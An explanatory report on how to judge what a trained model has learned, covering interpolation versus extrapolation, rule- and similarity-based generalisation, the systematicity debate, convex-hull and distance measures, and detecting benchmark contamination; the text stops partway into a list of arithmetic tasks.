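# Interpolation, extrapolation and systematic generalisation: how to judge what a trained model has learned

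## What the terms mean and why correct answers do not settle the question

In machine learning, generalisation is a trained model's success on cases that were not in its training data. A model that translates a new sentence, or names the animal in a new photograph, has generalised. It may have copied the answer to a similar case, blended the answers to several similar cases, or applied a rule that holds for every case of that kind. These methods can all produce the same correct answer, but they fail on different cases. A model that relies on similar examples tends to fail when a case is unlike any in its training data, while a model that applies the right rule should still succeed. Anyone who wants to rely on a model outside the conditions of its training therefore needs to know how it reaches its answers, as well as how often they are correct.

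Most such models learn from training data, which are pairs of inputs and correct outputs. Training adjusts a large set of numbers inside the model until its outputs come close to the correct ones. Researchers then try the model on test data, which are examples it has not seen. They usually take a good test score to suggest that the model has picked up real regularities and has not just memorised the training pairs, as Freeborn (2026) explains in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. How well the score supports that conclusion depends on how the test data relate to the training data. For decades, researchers mostly split a single dataset at random, according to Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*. The test data then follow the training distribution, meaning they cover the same range of cases with the same frequencies.

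Models became very good at such tests. Scores on GLUE, a collection of English-language tasks, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 in less than a year. A run of studies then found that models with excellent scores failed on slightly different data. Some of these models had relied on shortcuts. One popular task asks whether a second sentence follows from a first or contradicts it. Models answered many items correctly from the second sentence alone, without comparing the two, because negating words tended to go with the answer "contradiction".

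Distribution shift is any difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is tested on. Contamination occurs when the training data includes test items or near copies of them, so a model can pass by remembering. A random split guards poorly against both problems because it contains almost no shift and does not remove duplicates.

Even with clean data, the training examples never determine what a model will do with a new case, as Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022) point out at the start of *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*. Many patterns fit the same examples but give different answers on new cases. A learner's tendency to prefer some of these patterns over others is its inductive bias. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a learner who hears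 that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and has to guess another valid string. Two learners can make different guesses that both fit what they were told. One guesses "3,4 -> 5", thinking of the number line. The other guesses "3,4 -> 3" because that string shares more characters with the example.

### Where a case lies and how the model answers it

In this report, interpolation means answering a case that lies between known cases, and extrapolation means answering a case outside their range. Both terms describe where a test case lies relative to the training data, not how the model arrives at its answer. People confuse location with method when they say that a model "merely interpolates", as if it had to answer a case between known cases by averaging the cases around it.

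A small example shows the difference between the two. The training data are the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4), (4, 16) and (5, 25), where y is x squared. The point at x = 3 is missing. Three models could fit these data. The copier finds the nearest known x and repeats its y. The line-drawer joins neighbouring points with straight lines and extends the last line beyond the last point. The squarer has learned the rule and multiplies x by itself.

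| Learner | Answer at x = 3 | Answer at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Copier | 4 or 16 | 25 |
| Line-drawer | 10 | 70 |
| Squarer | 9 | 100 |

At x = 3, the known cases x = 2 and x = 4 are equally near, so the copier has no single nearest case to copy. The line-drawer's segment between them rises from 4 to 16, so its value halfway along is 10. At x = 10, the nearest known case is x = 5, so the copier gives 25. The line-drawer's last segment rises by 9 for each step in x, so five steps beyond x = 5 take it from 25 to 70.

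Suppose a tester accepts any answer within 15 per cent of the truth. At x = 3 the copier fails, but the line-drawer is only 11 per cent off and passes, as does the squarer. At x = 10 the line-drawer is 30 per cent off and fails. An exact test at x = 3 would also distinguish the line-drawer from the squarer, but real tests can seldom be exact, because measurements are noisy and a sentence has several acceptable translations. When the tolerance is loose, a test far outside the training range can distinguish blending from the rule even though a test in the gap cannot.

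Success outside the training range does not always mean that a model has learned a rule. Suppose the true values had levelled off at 25 from x = 5 onwards. At x = 10 the copier would then be right and the squarer badly wrong. The point x = 10 was a good test because the three learners gave different answers there, and its distance from the training data only helped to make those answers differ. Contamination can also spoil the test. If the pair (10, 100) had been in the training data, the copier would answer 100 as well.

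Nor does "the rule" name a single thing. Add to x squared the product x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 4)(x − 5), multiplied by 0.001. The extra term is zero at all five training points, so the new formula fits them perfectly. At x = 3 it gives 9.012, which hardly any test would notice, and at x = 10 it gives 121.6. A learner that follows this formula does apply one procedure everywhere, only the wrong one. (The philosopher Saul Kripke drew a more radical lesson from cases of this sort, that no finite record of use fixes which rule somebody follows.)

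Whether a test case lies within the range of the training data depends on how one describes the cases. Freeborn retells an experiment in which the psychologist Gary Marcus trained a small network to return whatever number it received, using only even numbers. The network did well on nearby even numbers but produced nonsense for odd ones. By size, 7 is inside the training data because it lies between 6 and 8. In binary, it is outside because it ends in 1, while every even number ends in 0. Images and text can be described in many more ways. One candidate for the boundary of the training data is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points with non-negative weights that sum to one, though researchers dispute whether it is the right boundary for data with hundreds of dimensions.

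### Two meanings of interpolation and two of analogy

Machine-learning researchers also say that a model interpolates its training data when it fits the data with zero error. The "interpolation threshold" is the size at which a model first does this as it is made larger. Freeborn explains that, under older theory, models beyond that size should memorise their training data and so do badly on new cases. In many modern networks, test error does rise around the threshold, but it falls again as the model grows further. Networks with millions of parameters can fit entirely random labels, yet the same kind of network generalises well when the labels are real. Zero training error is therefore compatible both with memorising the data and with having found the pattern.

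In this fitting sense, the copier, the line-drawer and the squarer all interpolate, since each returns the correct y at all five training points. A claim that large networks interpolate may therefore be true without helping us predict the output at x = 10. It is clearer to keep "interpolation" for cases that lie between known cases, to say in which space "between" is measured, and to call matching every training point a perfect fit to the training data.

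"Analogy" is ambiguous too. Often it means similarity-based generalisation (also called "exemplar-based" or "case-based"), in which a learner answers a new case by its resemblance to stored ones. It can also mean relational analogy, which carries a relation from one pair of things to another (A is to B as C is to D), even when the things don't look alike. Blank (1997), in *Learning to See Analogies*, describes the traditional account, in which a mapping pairs the objects, attributes and relations of a familiar source situation with those of a less familiar target.

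Resemblance can make such a mapping harder to find. In one of Blank's examples, two drawings of the letter A share many pixels, but the shared pixels belong to different parts of the letter, so a model that compared only pixels would have trouble matching the parts. In another, two family trees have the same shape, and only position in the tree helps identify the person in the second family who corresponds to Margaret in the first.

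Relational analogy seems closer to a rule, since a relation applied to every case is one. But a single pair rarely determines the relation. If 2 is to 4 as 3 is to x, then x could be 5, 6 or 9, depending on whether the relation is adding two, doubling or squaring. A model that solves an analogy has shown that it can carry over some relation, but not necessarily the one that holds across the domain.

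### Rules and similarity as two ends of a scale

Psychologists who study how people categorise things can place rules and similarity on one scale by counting the features that a decision uses. In the version that Dasgupta and colleagues adopt, a rule-based decision uses as few features as the category requires, while an exemplar-based decision uses many or all features to judge overall similarity to remembered members. For example, the rule for deciding whether 4,683 is even uses only the last digit. Someone who compares the whole number with remembered ones will notice that it matches 4,682 in three digits out of four, and may call it even. A person or model could also fall between the two, giving the last digit most of the weight and the other digits a little, and would be right most of the time.

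Neither end is better in general. As Dasgupta and colleagues point out, a learner that depends on every feature does worse on combinations it has not seen, and a learner that applies one rule everywhere may over-generalise where the data contain many rare cases. For example, a child who says "goed" has learned the English past-tense rule but not the exception for "go".

In 2005, psychologists debated whether rules and similarity lie at two ends of a single scale, and the idea met resistance. Smith (2005), in *Rule and similarity as prototype concepts*, accepted the scale, with typical cases at each end. On his view, a typical rule is explicit, the user can put it into words, and it directs attention to a few features, whereas typical similarity matches the object as a whole. Marcus (2005), in *Opposites detract*, objected that rules and similarity are not in conflict, so a domain may use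 either alone or both at once. *Instantiated rules and abstract analogy* (2005) described two processes that each have aspects of both, and questioned whether placing them on one line is informative. Dominey (2005), in *The discontinuity between rules and similarity*, asked for a demonstration that one mechanism, such as a neural network, could cover the whole range.

These objections seem right about mechanisms. A language model could well retrieve a memorised answer to one sum and compute the answer to the next. The scale is still useful for testing, because changing features one at a time shows which ones a decision depends on, even when the network cannot output its rule in words. But the scale does not measure whether those features are the right ones. The model that relied on negating words used very few features, which puts it near the rule end, but it had learned a bad shortcut. Rule-based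 generalisation, in the sense that matters here, therefore requires that the few features used be the relevant ones and that one procedure apply to every case in the domain.

### Systematic generalisation

Systematic generalisation means handling new combinations of familiar parts correctly because one has learned the rule for combining them. Fodor and Pylyshyn shaped the idea in their 1988 paper *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, which used an argument about human thought to attack connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with networks of simple linked units. Today's models descend from those networks.

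Fodor and Pylyshyn compared native speakers with someone who had learned English by memorising a huge phrase book. That person could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers have no such gaps, since anyone who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. (A speaker may know "cat" and not "deciduous conifer", but systematicity concerns only how known words combine.) This is easy to explain if sentences have parts. If "noun phrase, verb, noun phrase" is a form of English sentence, and "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases, then anyone who knows the form can say "John loves the girl", "the girl loves John" and the two other combinations. Thoughts must have parts too, they argued, because nobody can think that John loves the girl without being able to think the reverse. In a connectionist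 network, a link means only that one unit's activity affects another's, and nothing guarantees that the states for the two thoughts share any parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that such networks could at best describe how the brain implements a system of symbols.

In Griffiths and colleagues' summary of the debate, connectionists commonly replied that networks can be more systematic than the argument allows and that people are less systematic than it assumes.

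Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, found a logical fault in the argument that neural networks cannot combine parts. The argument considers networks in which each concept has its own unit, then extends its conclusion to networks that spread a concept over many units. But it exempts no network, so it also rules out those built to run an ordinary symbol-processing program, which everyone agrees can combine parts. Chalmers thought the mistake was to assume that a concept is always represented in the same place in the network. In a distributed network, the pattern for "John" can vary with John's role in the sentence, so "Mary hit John" and "John hit Mary" can be represented differently. Chalmers granted that this makes structured representation possible but does not guarantee it.

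Paul Smolensky's tensor products are one way to represent word order while using the same vector for a word in any position. Suppose "cats" is the vector (1, 0) and "dogs" is (0, 1). If a network represents a sentence by adding its word vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same total. Smolensky also gives each position a vector, such as (1, 0) for subject and (0, 1) for object. He multiplies each word vector by its position vector, which produces a table of numbers, and then adds the tables. Leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" gives a table with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), while "dogs chase cats" gives one with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0).

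O'Reilly, Petrov and colleagues give evidence for the reply about people in *How Limited Systematicity Emerges*. Readers take "flies" differently in "time flies like an arrow" and "fruit flies like a banana". People also easily solve some reasoning tasks when the subject is the drinking age, but often fail when the same logic is put in abstract terms. The researchers place all processing on a range between a lookup table, which can handle every special case but doesn't generalise to anything new, and a purely combinatorial system, which generalises readily but can't handle exceptions. They think human thought mixes systems from different points along that range.

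The dispute continues, and the latest exchange shows why behaviour alone does not settle it. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, reported that they had met the 1988 challenge by training a network on many small tasks that required combining parts. The tasks used made-up words, some standing for coloured discs and others for operations such as "repeat three times". Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested the same network on 100 random strings from the grammar used in the original evaluation, trying every pairing of words with colours. The network was right under every pairing for 51 strings and wrong under every pairing for 25. It had learned to repeat a disc two to eight times but could not learn to repeat it once or nine times. When they retrained it without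 rules of length four, it did not handle those reliably either, although four lies inside the range. A learner with a general notion of repeating would not have such a gap. Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on the new strings, so the comparison with humans remains open.

Goodale and Mascarenhas also raise a problem that no test score can resolve. Suppose a language has exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A system that simply lists them would behave perfectly, but nothing in the list would explain why it has these four and none is missing. Fodor and Pylyshyn were always asking what kind of system guarantees the full set, which is why the definition of systematic generalisation contains the word "because". In practice, testers choose combinations that were absent from the training data, which makes a complete list implausible, though not impossible.

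Studying the inside of networks gives more direct evidence about the "because". In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos, Smolensky and colleagues (2026) found that tensor products closely approximate the internal states of seven language models, though nobody had designed the models that way. By editing those states, they could make a model treat "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" as if the lawyer were the clever one. A follower of Fodor and Pylyshyn can answer that such networks merely implement symbols, and *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) repeats the old argument that the symbols would then still provide the whole psychological explanation. That dispute matters less for judging a model than for a theory of mind, because if the structure is there and the model uses it, there is reason to expect success on new combinations, whichever level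 of description explains that success.

### Where the terms sit in research on generalisation

Hupkes and colleagues reviewed 449 papers on language processing, containing 619 experiments, and found little agreement on what "generalisation" means. They classified the experiments along five axes.

| Axis | Main options |
|---|---|
| Motivation | practical, cognitive (does it generalise like a person?), intrinsic (did it learn the intended task?), fairness |
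| Type of generalisation | compositional, structural, across tasks, across languages, across domains, robustness |
| Type of shift | covariate, label, full, assumed |
| Source of the shift | natural data, natural data split on purpose, one part generated, all generated |
| Place of the shift | between different stages: pretraining, further training, testing |

Systematic generalisation falls mostly under the compositional type. Three of the other types are forms of transfer, in which a model uses what it learned in one domain, task or language in another. Length generalisation means handling inputs that are longer, or need more steps, than any in training. It is not a separate type, because length is only one of the properties an experimenter can use to divide the data. Shortcuts such as the negating words come under robustness.

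The probability of seeing input x with answer y is p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x), where p(x) is how often x occurs and p(y|x) is how likely y is to be the answer to it. The types of shift differ in which of these two factors changes. In a covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. The test at x = 10 is a covariate shift because the inputs move outside the training range but squaring is still correct. In a label shift, p(x) stays the same and p(y|x) changes. For example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. If the tester had kept the old inputs but started marking cubes as correct, all three learners would have failed, and the tester would have learned nothing from this about how they worked. In a full shift, both factors change.

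All five axes describe the experiment and not the model's method, so an experiment on the copier and one on the squarer could have identical entries. The taxonomy is a guide to where the test cases lie, but sometimes researchers don't know even that. Hupkes and colleagues call a shift "assumed" when researchers take it for granted, without checking, that the test differs from the training data. Sometimes they cannot check, because the developers of many large models keep the training data private. Outsiders then cannot tell whether a supposedly new case was new to the model.

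## Deciding whether a test case lies inside the training data

Under the convex-hull definition, a test case is inside the training data if it equals a weighted average of the training cases. Suppose a model learned to predict a car's braking distance from its speed and load, using only three cars: an empty one at 30 km/h, an empty one at 110 km/h, and one carrying 500 kg at 30 km/h. On a chart of speed against load, the hull is the triangle with these three points as its corners. A car at 60 km/h carrying 150 kg lies inside it, because weighting the three training cars by 0.325, 0.375 and 0.3 gives both its speed and its load.

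With thousands of training cases, a computer looks for the weights by solving a linear programme, which is a search for numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. Each training case has one unknown weight, and each measurement adds one equation. If no set of weights works, the test case is outside. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, instead looked for a flat boundary that separates the test case from all the training cases. For example, each car can be scored by (speed − 30)/80 + load/500. The training cars score 0, 1 and 1, so no weighted average of them can score more than 1. A car at 110 km/h carrying 500 kg scores 2, so it is outside.

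A test case lies outside the training data if even one way of combining its values into a score ranks it above every training case. A photograph has thousands of pixel values, which can be combined in infinitely many ways, so a new photograph nearly always scores higher than every training photograph on at least one of them.

### Why almost every new image is outside

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, quote a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points scattered evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As the 2021 paper states it, when d is large, a new point almost surely falls inside the convex hull of N earlier points if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and almost surely outside if N is below. For d = 100, that threshold is about 11 trillion points, and even a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions.

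Bárány and Füredi asked how many points one can draw before any of them falls inside the hull of the others. Far more points are needed before a typical new point falls inside the hull. Similarly, in a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, but a newcomer has only a 6% chance of sharing one with somebody there. *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou, 2020) gives the thresholds for a new point, which are about d^(d/2) points for a ball in d dimensions and about 2.139^d for a cube. At d = 100, these are about 10^100 and 10^33. The formulas describe the limit as d grows, so these figures are rough, but no dataset will come near either of them.

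Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images, because images do not fill their space evenly as these points do. They used MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (about a million larger photographs). In one set of experiments, they cropped each image to a central patch or shrank the whole image, and varied the number of pixel values up to 147, which is less than 1% of the values in an ImageNet picture. The share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell exponentially as the number of values grew.

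New images might fall inside the hull if each image is represented by its embedding, the list of numbers a network uses internally to describe it. Balestriero and colleagues took the 512-number embeddings of ResNet-18, an image-recognition network trained on ImageNet, and picked 10, 20 or 30 of the numbers at random. The table gives the share of test images inside the hull.

| Images | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
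|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

The same network with random, untrained weights gave similar figures, falling from around 90% to between 0 and 3%. With a random linear projection of the pixels to 30 numbers, more images fell inside, 15% for CIFAR and 22% for ImageNet. With all 512 numbers the shares cannot be higher, because any weighting of the training images that reproduces all 512 also reproduces any 30 of them.

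Yousefzadeh checked whole images and found that every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 lay outside the convex hull of the training images, both in pixel space and in the 64 values produced by a layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10. The test images were not very far outside, however. In pixel space, the farthest CIFAR-10 test image was about 3,500 units from the hull, while two training images were on average 4,838 units apart and the two most distant were 13,621 apart.

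### Whether being outside predicts anything

Balestriero and colleagues concluded that the models people use are always extrapolating. Since many of these models perform very well, they also concluded that extrapolation in this sense does not indicate how well a model generalises. The reasoning is sound for these datasets, because if every test image lies outside the training data, that fact cannot distinguish the images a model gets right from those it gets wrong.

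We also can't infer a model's method from whether a test case lies inside the convex hull of the training data. A training photograph with a little random noise added will almost certainly lie outside the hull. The copier from the squares example would still name it correctly by finding the original, so a model can extrapolate in this sense by copying.

Moving a test case into the convex hull of the training images does not necessarily make it easier to classify. In *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021) replaced each CIFAR-10 test image with the nearest point on the hull, which is a blend of training images. These blends count as interpolation by the hull definition, yet a network's accuracy on them fell from above 90% to 33%. The drop is only weak evidence against the network, because the blends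 look vague and people would struggle to name many of them too.

The label "extrapolation" is also too broad. It covers both a new photograph of a cat and an X-ray of a liver, since both lie outside the convex hull of CIFAR-10, but nobody expects a model trained on animals and vehicles to read X-rays. Yousefzadeh and Mollick therefore propose speaking of extrapolation within the scope that the training data define, though they leave the tester to decide where that scope ends.

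Other factors predict a model's success on a test case better than the label "inside" or "outside" the training data. One is whether the training data covered the features that the test case depends on. In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026), a network trained on handwritten digits classified printed 0 to 5 and 8 relatively well, but 6, 7 and 9 poorly. The paper proposes that a network fails when an input depends on directions in its feature space that the training data left empty. Another factor is the function that the model has to learn. In *Into the danger zone*, Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) proved error rates for predictions outside the training distribution and showed that the region where such predictions stay reliable depends on how smooth the function is. They also cite a growing body of work in scientific computing in which networks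 predict well much further from the training distribution than pessimistic guarantees imply.

### Measuring along the surface where the data lie

Critics of the 2021 paper accept its geometry but object to the space in which it defines interpolation. For example, if the training points lie on a circle, a new point on the circle is never inside the polygon that joins them, because the polygon's sides cut across the circle's interior. But a single number, the angle, is enough to describe each point, and the new point's angle lies between those of two training points.

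Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated this and simulated data that ran along a single curve through several dimensions. The number of samples needed to keep new points inside the hull still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the curve bent through. Extra dimensions had no effect only if the data stayed on a flat slice of the space. The critics think this result shows the hull is the wrong test for curved data.

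The textbook *Deep Learning with Python* (third edition, 2025), by François Chollet and Matthew Watson, describes the alternative, interpolation along a manifold. An MNIST image has 256^784 possible pixel settings, and hardly any of them look like digits. Those that do form a connected, curved surface, or manifold. One can morph any digit into any other through a series of images that all look like digits, whereas averaging two digits pixel by pixel usually produces an image that is not a digit. On this account, a network learns to approximate the surface and interpolates along it, so it can handle cases close to those it has seen. The book calls this local generalisation.

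To apply this idea, a tester needs some description of the surface. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, supplied one for small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The last layer before the answer had 128 numbers. An autoencoder, a second network with a narrow middle, compressed these into 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and then rebuilt the 128. When Bonnasse-Gahot fed the rebuilt numbers back into the original network, eight compressed numbers, and sometimes only four, were enough to preserve its accuracy. In those small spaces, the vast majority of test images lay inside the hull of the training images.

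Balestriero and colleagues had also found about 90% inside at ten dimensions, so the high share here is to be expected. The new finding is that the last layer uses so few numbers. A new photograph of a cat lands among the training cats in that layer because the earlier layers have already extracted what it has in common with them. Its position is a sign that the network has generalised, but it doesn't show how.

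Bonnasse-Gahot's more useful result comes from the 16-number space, where about half the test images were inside the hull and half outside. Distance to the nearest training image predicted whether the network would be right. Hull membership did not do so reliably across the networks and datasets. An image far from any training image was more likely to be misclassified even if it was inside the hull, and a close one outside it was likely to be classified correctly. (With some measures of distance the pattern broke down for the simpler networks on CIFAR-10, which performed poorly anyway.)

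New images lie outside the hull of the training data in pixel space and in the embeddings that Balestriero and colleagues tested, but mostly inside it in Bonnasse-Gahot's compressed spaces. Whether this counts as interpolation depends on the space one chooses to measure in, so much of the dispute is about the word. Ruis reproduces some of Balestriero and colleagues' simulations in a blog post with the same title as their paper, *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, and suspects that the two camps mean different things by the same terms. Freeborn thinks both accounts are probably right, and adds that networks are likely to do badly beyond the surface on which their data lie.

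The textbook's warning never to expect more from a deep learning model than "crude interpolation between its training samples" is a claim about how the model produces its outputs, not a matter of definition. Measuring where test cases lie relative to the training data cannot establish it.

*Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (Ord, 2024) divides the cases outside the hull into two kinds. If the weights must still sum to one but may be negative, the weighted sums extend beyond the hull and fill a flat space called the affine hull. Ord uses "extrapolation" for cases outside the original hull but within the affine hull, and "hyperpolation" for cases outside both. For the three cars, the affine hull is the whole chart of speed against load. If all three braked on dry roads, a test on a wet road lies outside the affine hull, however ordinary the speed and load. The distinction is useful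 because it identifies factors that never varied in training, so the data contain no direct evidence of their effects.

A model can still succeed in such cases. Ord's example is the curve √(x² + 1), a slice through the cone √(x² + y²) at y = 1. Someone who saw only the slice might guess the cone because its formula is simpler. Ord also notes that the distinction between inside and outside can fail on a closed surface such as a sphere, because a polygon drawn on it bounds two finite regions and neither is obviously the inside. Distance to the data is still well defined there.

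### Choosing a measure

A tester can check whether a test case lies inside the convex hull of the training data, measure its distance to the nearest training example, or compare each known factor with its range in training. The three methods can give different results, as they do for these test cars.

| Test car | Within both training ranges? | Inside the hull? | Difference from the nearest training cars |
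|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h, 150 kg | yes | yes | 30 km/h and 150 kg from the slow, empty car |
| 110 km/h, 500 kg | yes | no | 500 kg from one car, 80 km/h from another |
| 112 km/h, empty | no | no | 2 km/h from the fast, empty car |

The hull suits problems with a few meaningful measurements. Changing units, such as from kilograms to pounds, does not affect the result, and the hull excludes the heavy, fast car that the separate ranges include. Engineers use it when software searches for the best design using a function learned from data, because the search might otherwise settle on a design about which the data give no information. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) describes how to add the hull to such a search as extra variables and linear constraints. The amount of computation rises with the number of training cases. With a hundred or more measurements, the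 hull may rule out too much, and one remedy is to enlarge it. The hull also includes gaps in the data, so the car at 60 km/h is inside the triangle even though it is not close to any training case.

Distance to the nearest training example reveals gaps in the training data and still works with thousands of dimensions. Because distance is a matter of degree, the tester can also plot accuracy against it. But somebody has to decide what counts as near, such as whether a difference of 30 km/h is larger than one of 150 kg. For images, Yousefzadeh and Mollick found that the CIFAR-10 test images farthest from the hull in pixel space were mostly black or white ones, whereas those farthest in a network's last layer may be images that resemble little in the training set. If the embedding comes from the model under test and that model ignores some feature, two cases that differ only in that feature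 will have nearly the same embedding, and the tester will mistake a new case for a familiar one. An embedding from a separate model is safer. To judge whether a distance is large, the tester can compare it with the distances between training examples, which in CIFAR-10 pixels start at 701 for the closest pair.

Comparing a test case with the training data's range on each known factor gives the result that is easiest to interpret, because the tester can see which property falls outside the training range. This requires cases whose size, speed or length somebody has recorded or set. Taylor Webb and colleagues built such a dataset, the Visual Analogy Extrapolation Challenge, from simple shapes that vary in brightness, size and position. Yousefzadeh and Mollick report that the networks tended to perform worse the further the test cases were from the training region. Checking ranges misses unfamiliar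 combinations of factors, as well as any factor that nobody recorded, such as whether the road was wet.

For most image and language models, the best default is to measure the distance from the test case to the nearest training example. Whenever the tester controls how the cases are generated, it is best to also check whether each factor falls within its range in the training data. The convex hull of the training data is worth computing when each case is described by only a few measurements.

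### Searching the training data for copies

All three measures work only if the tester can see the training data. A large language model is trained on trillions of words, and a test question that seems far from the examples the tester has checked may have a copy in the rest of the data.

Developers usually try to keep test items out of the training data by deleting training texts that share a long run of characters or words with a test item, but this misses reworded versions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for semantic duplicates, their term for training texts that set the same task as a test item, or a broader task that includes it, in different words. For example, one test item asked for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained such a function with different names and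 a different layout.

One study used Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish its training data. The researchers converted a random 1% of its pretraining data and all of its later training data, about 260 gigabytes of text, into embeddings, which took two days on eight graphics processors. For each test item, they retrieved the closest texts by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They then used a language model to check whether a match was a real duplicate.

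The search found duplicates for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. The MBPP figure is less alarming than it sounds, since exercises such as flattening a list appear wherever people teach programming, but solving them still shows little about how a model would handle new problems. Reproductions of several developers' filters each removed at most 6.5% of the duplicates, and all of them together removed 11% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. Word-for-word copies had also been missed, including at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, in one of the training datasets. The Olmo team has since fixed this error.

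In these results, between 60 and 85% of the matches with a similarity above 0.8 were duplicates, so a close nearest neighbour does not prove copying, and a person or a program still has to read both texts. The search also has to go beyond the closest text, which was a duplicate for only 28% of CodeForces problems. For most of the others, the researchers found a duplicate only by checking the hundred closest texts. Finding no duplicate in a sample of the corpus is even weaker evidence, because a 1% sample has a 99% chance of missing a text that occurs once. The corpus must hold about 300 scattered copies before the sample has a 95% chance of containing one.

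Dropping contaminated items from a test may not make the score on the rest trustworthy, because training on duplicates of some items can also raise accuracy on the others. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by about as much on the other half, which had no duplicates in the training data. When they mixed in duplicates at the rate they estimated for real training data, 4 texts in 10,000, accuracy on the half without duplicates still rose by 10 to 11 points. Similar texts that were not duplicates barely raised accuracy.

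The researchers call such gains shallow generalisation when they do not carry over to related tests. For MuSR, the evidence that they do not carry over is weak, because the related test was so hard that Olmo 3 scored 28%, when guessing gives about 24%. But the gain on the untouched half still undermines the remedy of deleting contaminated items, because the model keeps its advantage on the items that remain.

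### When the training data are secret

People who cannot see the training data have to rely on the model's behaviour or on dates. Some methods use the probability that a language model assigns to a piece of text. If the probability is unusually high for the exact wording of a test item, the item was probably in the training data. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey on language models, later training on human feedback can erase these traces, so a negative result from a finished chatbot is hard to trust. Many commercial models do not provide probabilities. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) covers audits in which the auditor can only put questions to the model and read its answers.

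A simpler approach is to use problems published after the model's training data ends, or to write new ones and keep them unpublished. This rules out word-for-word copies of the new problems in the training data, but the data may still contain older problems with the same solution. The protection is also temporary. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how websites and derived datasets quickly copy a new benchmark, and how developers collect those copies when they refresh their training data.

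Finding contamination does not tell anyone how much it raised the score. *LeakScale* (2026) treats that as a question of cause and effect to estimate separately. The MuSR experiment illustrates one way to do so even without the original data. Spiesberger and colleagues repeated it on Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, whose training data are not public, and started the clean run and the contaminated run from the same model. Whatever the model had seen before affected both runs, so the difference between them came from the added duplicates. (With image models, researchers have gone further and retrained from the start without near-duplicates of the test set.)

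*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, compares four approaches to detecting contamination and finds that none covers every type. It recommends that an audit record what kind of contamination it looked for, what access it had, which examples it used to calibrate the detector, the detector's false-alarm rate, and the time between the benchmark's release and the model's training-data cutoff. The false-alarm rate matters most when an audit reports contamination, and missed cases matter most when it reports none.

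A model that can search the web may find the answers to a public benchmark during the test, and no check of the training data will catch this. Researchers call it search-time contamination. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) draws on literature that includes this problem to classify contamination by the safeguard it defeats. The tester also has to block or log such a model's searches.

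## Removing or adding similar training examples to see whether the answer depends on them

A test case may resemble some training examples without the model having used them to answer it. Retraining the model on altered data tests this directly. If the model relies on similar examples, removing them should make its answer wrong, and adding misleading ones should shift its answer towards theirs. A model that applies a rule should give the same answer after either change, as long as the remaining data are enough to learn the rule.

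In the squares example, suppose the tester removes the training points at x = 2 and x = 4 and asks the three learners again for the answer at x = 3. The nearest remaining points are at x = 1 and x = 5, so the copier answers 1 or 25. The line-drawer, whose earlier answer of 10 was close enough to pass, now answers 13 and fails. The squarer still answers 9. If the tester puts the two points back and adds a false one, (3.1, 20), the copier answers 20 and the line-drawer about 18.5, while the squarer treats the new point as an error and still answers 9.

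A model with less training data may do worse for that reason alone, so the tester needs a control, which is a second copy of the model trained with at least as many randomly chosen examples removed. If the model does worse only when the similar examples are removed, the answer depended on those examples or on information that only they contained. Much of the disagreement about these experiments concerns the second possibility.

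### Withholding a block of sums

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, applied the removal test to language models doing arithmetic. They used five tasks:

- ordinary addition of two numbers from 0 to 99
- the same addition written in base 9
- addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113
- computing a + 2b + 3
- a word problem that gives the number of heads and legs on a farm and asks how many rabbits and chickens there are

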